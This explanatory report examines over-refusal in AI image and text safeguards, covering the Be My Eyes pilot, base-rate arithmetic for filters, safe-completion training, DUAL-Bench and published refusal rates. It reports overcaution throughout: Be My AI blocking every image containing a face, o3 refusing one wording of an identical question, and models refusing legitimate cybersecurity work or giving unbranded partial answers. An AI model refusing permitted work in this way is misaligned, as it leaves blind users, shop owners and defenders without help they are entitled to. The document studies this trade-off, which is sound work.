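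Developers can sometimes decide which requests to allow based on what the user supplies. Opus 5's safeguards allow a search for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but block the same search in compiled programs, where it is more often an attacker's technique. Anthropic accepts that this blocks some innocent work. Judging by what the user supplies doesn't work for screenshots of public websites, because both a site's owner and a fraudster can take them.

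### Faces in the Be My Eyes pilot

Be My Eyes makes tools for blind and partially sighted people. In March 2023 it began testing Be My AI, which used GPT-4V to describe photographs from a user's phone. The pilot began with nearly 200 testers. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI. One user told the American Foundation for the Blind that the tool added "another layer of dignity" because it gave blind people more anonymity in doing things that normally require sighted help.

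The testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (18 September 2023) explained that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them out for privacy reasons. Be My Eyes stressed that its users wanted descriptions, not identification. It said that without these descriptions, blind people found it harder to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos and social media.

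For a time, Be My AI's restriction went further and blocked every image containing a face, David Redmond reported for the charity Vision Ireland. Such a block also withholds descriptions of the room, the writing and anything else in the photograph. Redmond didn't dismiss the privacy concerns, though, and recalled that the tool had once named a person unprompted.

A week after the Be My Eyes post, OpenAI published its plan to allow descriptions of people without naming them. GPT-4V still refused most questions about age and race, which a sighted person often judges at a glance. Users could switch to a human volunteer when the AI failed, but they then lost the anonymity that some of them valued.

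Since then, developers have relaxed the limits on describing people more than the limits on naming them. Blind people now use image-describing apps as mirrors, which the 2023 block would have made impossible. In 2023 OpenAI hoped eventually to let blind people recognise others as sighted people do, but a ban on naming anyone, like the one Claude follows, prevents that.

More people now depend on these decisions. Be My Eyes had 500,000 blind and partially sighted users in 2023 and has since passed a million, according to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*. Microsoft and OpenAI are the foundation's first backers.

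### One harmful request in 10,000

Even an accurate filter can turn away many more honest users than offenders. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These are invented figures. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, of which the filter catches 99. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless requests, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The chance that a flagged request is harmful is

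$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 0.0098$$

Just under 1 per cent of flagged requests come from offenders. If the service blocks every flagged request automatically, it turns away 101 honest users for each offender it stops. Blocking is worthwhile only if one harmful answer does more than 101 times as much damage as one mistaken refusal. That is clearly true of help with a biological weapon, but less obvious for a login page that the offender could get from a phishing kit anyway.

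The service could instead use the filter to select requests for further review. If a second check had the same accuracy and made its errors independently of the first, it would confirm about 98 of the 99 harmful requests and miss about one. It would also wrongly confirm about 100 of the harmless ones, so roughly half of the requests still flagged would be harmful. A person spending two minutes on each would finish in under seven hours, compared with 337 hours for reviewing everything the first filter flagged.

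A second check works only if it uses different information from the first, such as the account's history or proof of who owns a website. Human review may expose private photographs to staff, and it is too slow for a blind person who wants to know who has just sat down opposite them.

The proportion of flags that are false alarms also depends on how common harmful requests are. Among accounts where one request in 100 is harmful, half the requests flagged by the original filter would be harmful. This is a reason to set stricter limits for accounts that already look suspicious, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra, provided the company identifies those accounts correctly. Another option is to make false alarms less disruptive, as Anthropic does by passing flagged requests to a less capable model.

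### Safe completion

A model can also give part of the help a user wants. Safe completion, a method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, trains the model to give the most helpful response the safety policy allows, which may still be a refusal.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a technical question about fireworks, worded in two ways. OpenAI's o3 had been trained to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. It answered one version in full and refused the other entirely, although both asked for the same information. An honest user who happened to choose the second wording would have got no help.

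Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that reason about a written safety policy and then choose between a full answer, general help without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. In the second, the model writes responses of its own, and two automated graders score each one between 0 and 1, for helpfulness ($h$) and safety ($s$). The reward is

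$$r=h\times s$$

The invented scores below show how this might work for a stranger's request to copy a bank's sign-in page:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy with the bank's logo | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy with the logo but no working form | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Generic sign-in page without the bank's branding | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

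Multiplying the scores gives a dangerous answer zero, however useful it is, and gives a bare refusal a low score. The graders also count indirect help, such as a safer alternative, which rewards the model for helping even when it declines a request.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to use safe completion. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's safety-related traffic, mostly or entirely text, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on malicious ones. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent.

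The automated helpfulness scores should be read with more caution. They run from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal and 2 for a refusal with safety advice. The largest gain, more than a point, came on malicious requests, and much of it could reflect better-explained refusals, which would do little for a shop owner who needs her website back.

Partial help can also hide over-refusal. In PhishGen, GPT-5.1 often produced a generic login page without the brand, much like the third response in the table. That is a good response to a phisher, but the bank's own designer would have to start again, and a count of refusals would not include this case.

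Anthropic found that Opus 5 explained its refusals more fully than Opus 4.8, but sometimes in enough detail to help a user anticipate a platform's defences. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious approach, which keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and suggesting alternatives.

### When the image contains something harmful

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) directly tested over-refusal with images. It gave 18 models pictures of written requests, some harmful and some harmless, and asked them only to describe the pictures. Nearly all the models described the harmless pictures almost every time. The exception was Llama 4 Scout, which refused 12.7 per cent of them.

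GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70.4 per cent of the harmful pictures, while GPT-5 refused only 2.8 per cent. Ren and colleagues wanted the models to describe each picture and warn about its content without repeating the harmful text. GPT-5 Nano did this most often, in 12.9 per cent of cases. GPT-5 did so in 2.2 per cent, despite its safe-completion training.

Those low scores depend partly on a debatable standard. The pictures contained harmful requests, and reading a request aloud is much less dangerous than fulfilling it. A description of the typeface that leaves out the words would be useless to a blind person who wants to know what a poster or a threatening message says. GPT-5's direct answers may therefore have served some users better than the response the benchmark rewards, but GPT-4.1's refusals are harder to defend.

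### Published over-refusal rates

A developer can make a model look safer by having it refuse more, so safety scores are more informative when reported with a measure of over-refusal. OpenAI plots the two together for GPT-6 Astra. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or attach excessive or judgmental caveats.

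This joint improvement is good evidence that Astra didn't become safer simply by refusing more. The evidence doesn't extend to images, because OpenAI's image tests contain only disallowed requests, and a model that refused every picture would score perfectly.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives rates for five models. The test prompts concern sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, and they cover 16 policy areas in seven languages:

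| Model | Refused through the API | Refused on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | Not available there |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% |

All four models available on claude.ai refused more harmless requests there, where Anthropic adds safety instructions. For Opus 5, over-refusal rose by 0.38 percentage points, while the rate of harmless responses to harmful prompts rose from 96.34 to 98.54 per cent. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, these changes would mean about two fewer harmful answers and 3,800 more mistaken refusals per million requests. The actual number of mistaken refusals should be much lower, because most everyday requests are less sensitive than the test prompts. The two settings also differ in how often the model reasons before answering, so the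 instructions may not explain the whole change.

These rates leave out the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. The Fable 5 model refused one harmless prompt in 10,000, but just under 5 per cent of its sessions at launch may have involved a switch to a weaker model. Some of those switches were justified, and a session can contain many prompts, but the refusal rate alone understates how often the safeguards affect legitimate users. In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's classifiers would still block some benign uses and were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

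Averages can also hide problems in a particular kind of work. In tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Anthropic's description of the over-refusal test doesn't mention images. Zhang and colleagues found that even a blank image made some open-weight models refuse many more harmless requests, so text results may be a poor guide to how often models refuse requests with images. The published rates also don't cover the shop owner's screenshot or the blind user's photograph.

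### Access for verified professionals

Developers can also ask users to prove who they are. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Security teams can also apply to use advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

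Verification lets a service place stricter limits on unverified users without blocking professionals, but it suits organisations better than freelancers or hobbyists, who may have no institution to vouch for them. Someone malicious can also gain access to a verified account, so the service still has to monitor it.

A similar check could work for websites. Owners already place a code on their domain to prove to search engines and other services that they control it, and a site builder could ask for the same proof before copying a sign-in page. The shop owner could pass this check in minutes, while a phisher would fail it for lack of control over the real site's domain. A security trainer would need permission from the company whose page the exercise imitates.

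Faces are a harder case. Blind people might have to disclose their disability to a technology company to get fuller descriptions, and proof of blindness wouldn't show that the person in the photograph had agreed to be identified. An app such as Be My Eyes could vouch for its users as a group, so they wouldn't each have to prove their blindness to the model's developer. The developer would still have to decide how much the app may reveal about the people in their pictures.
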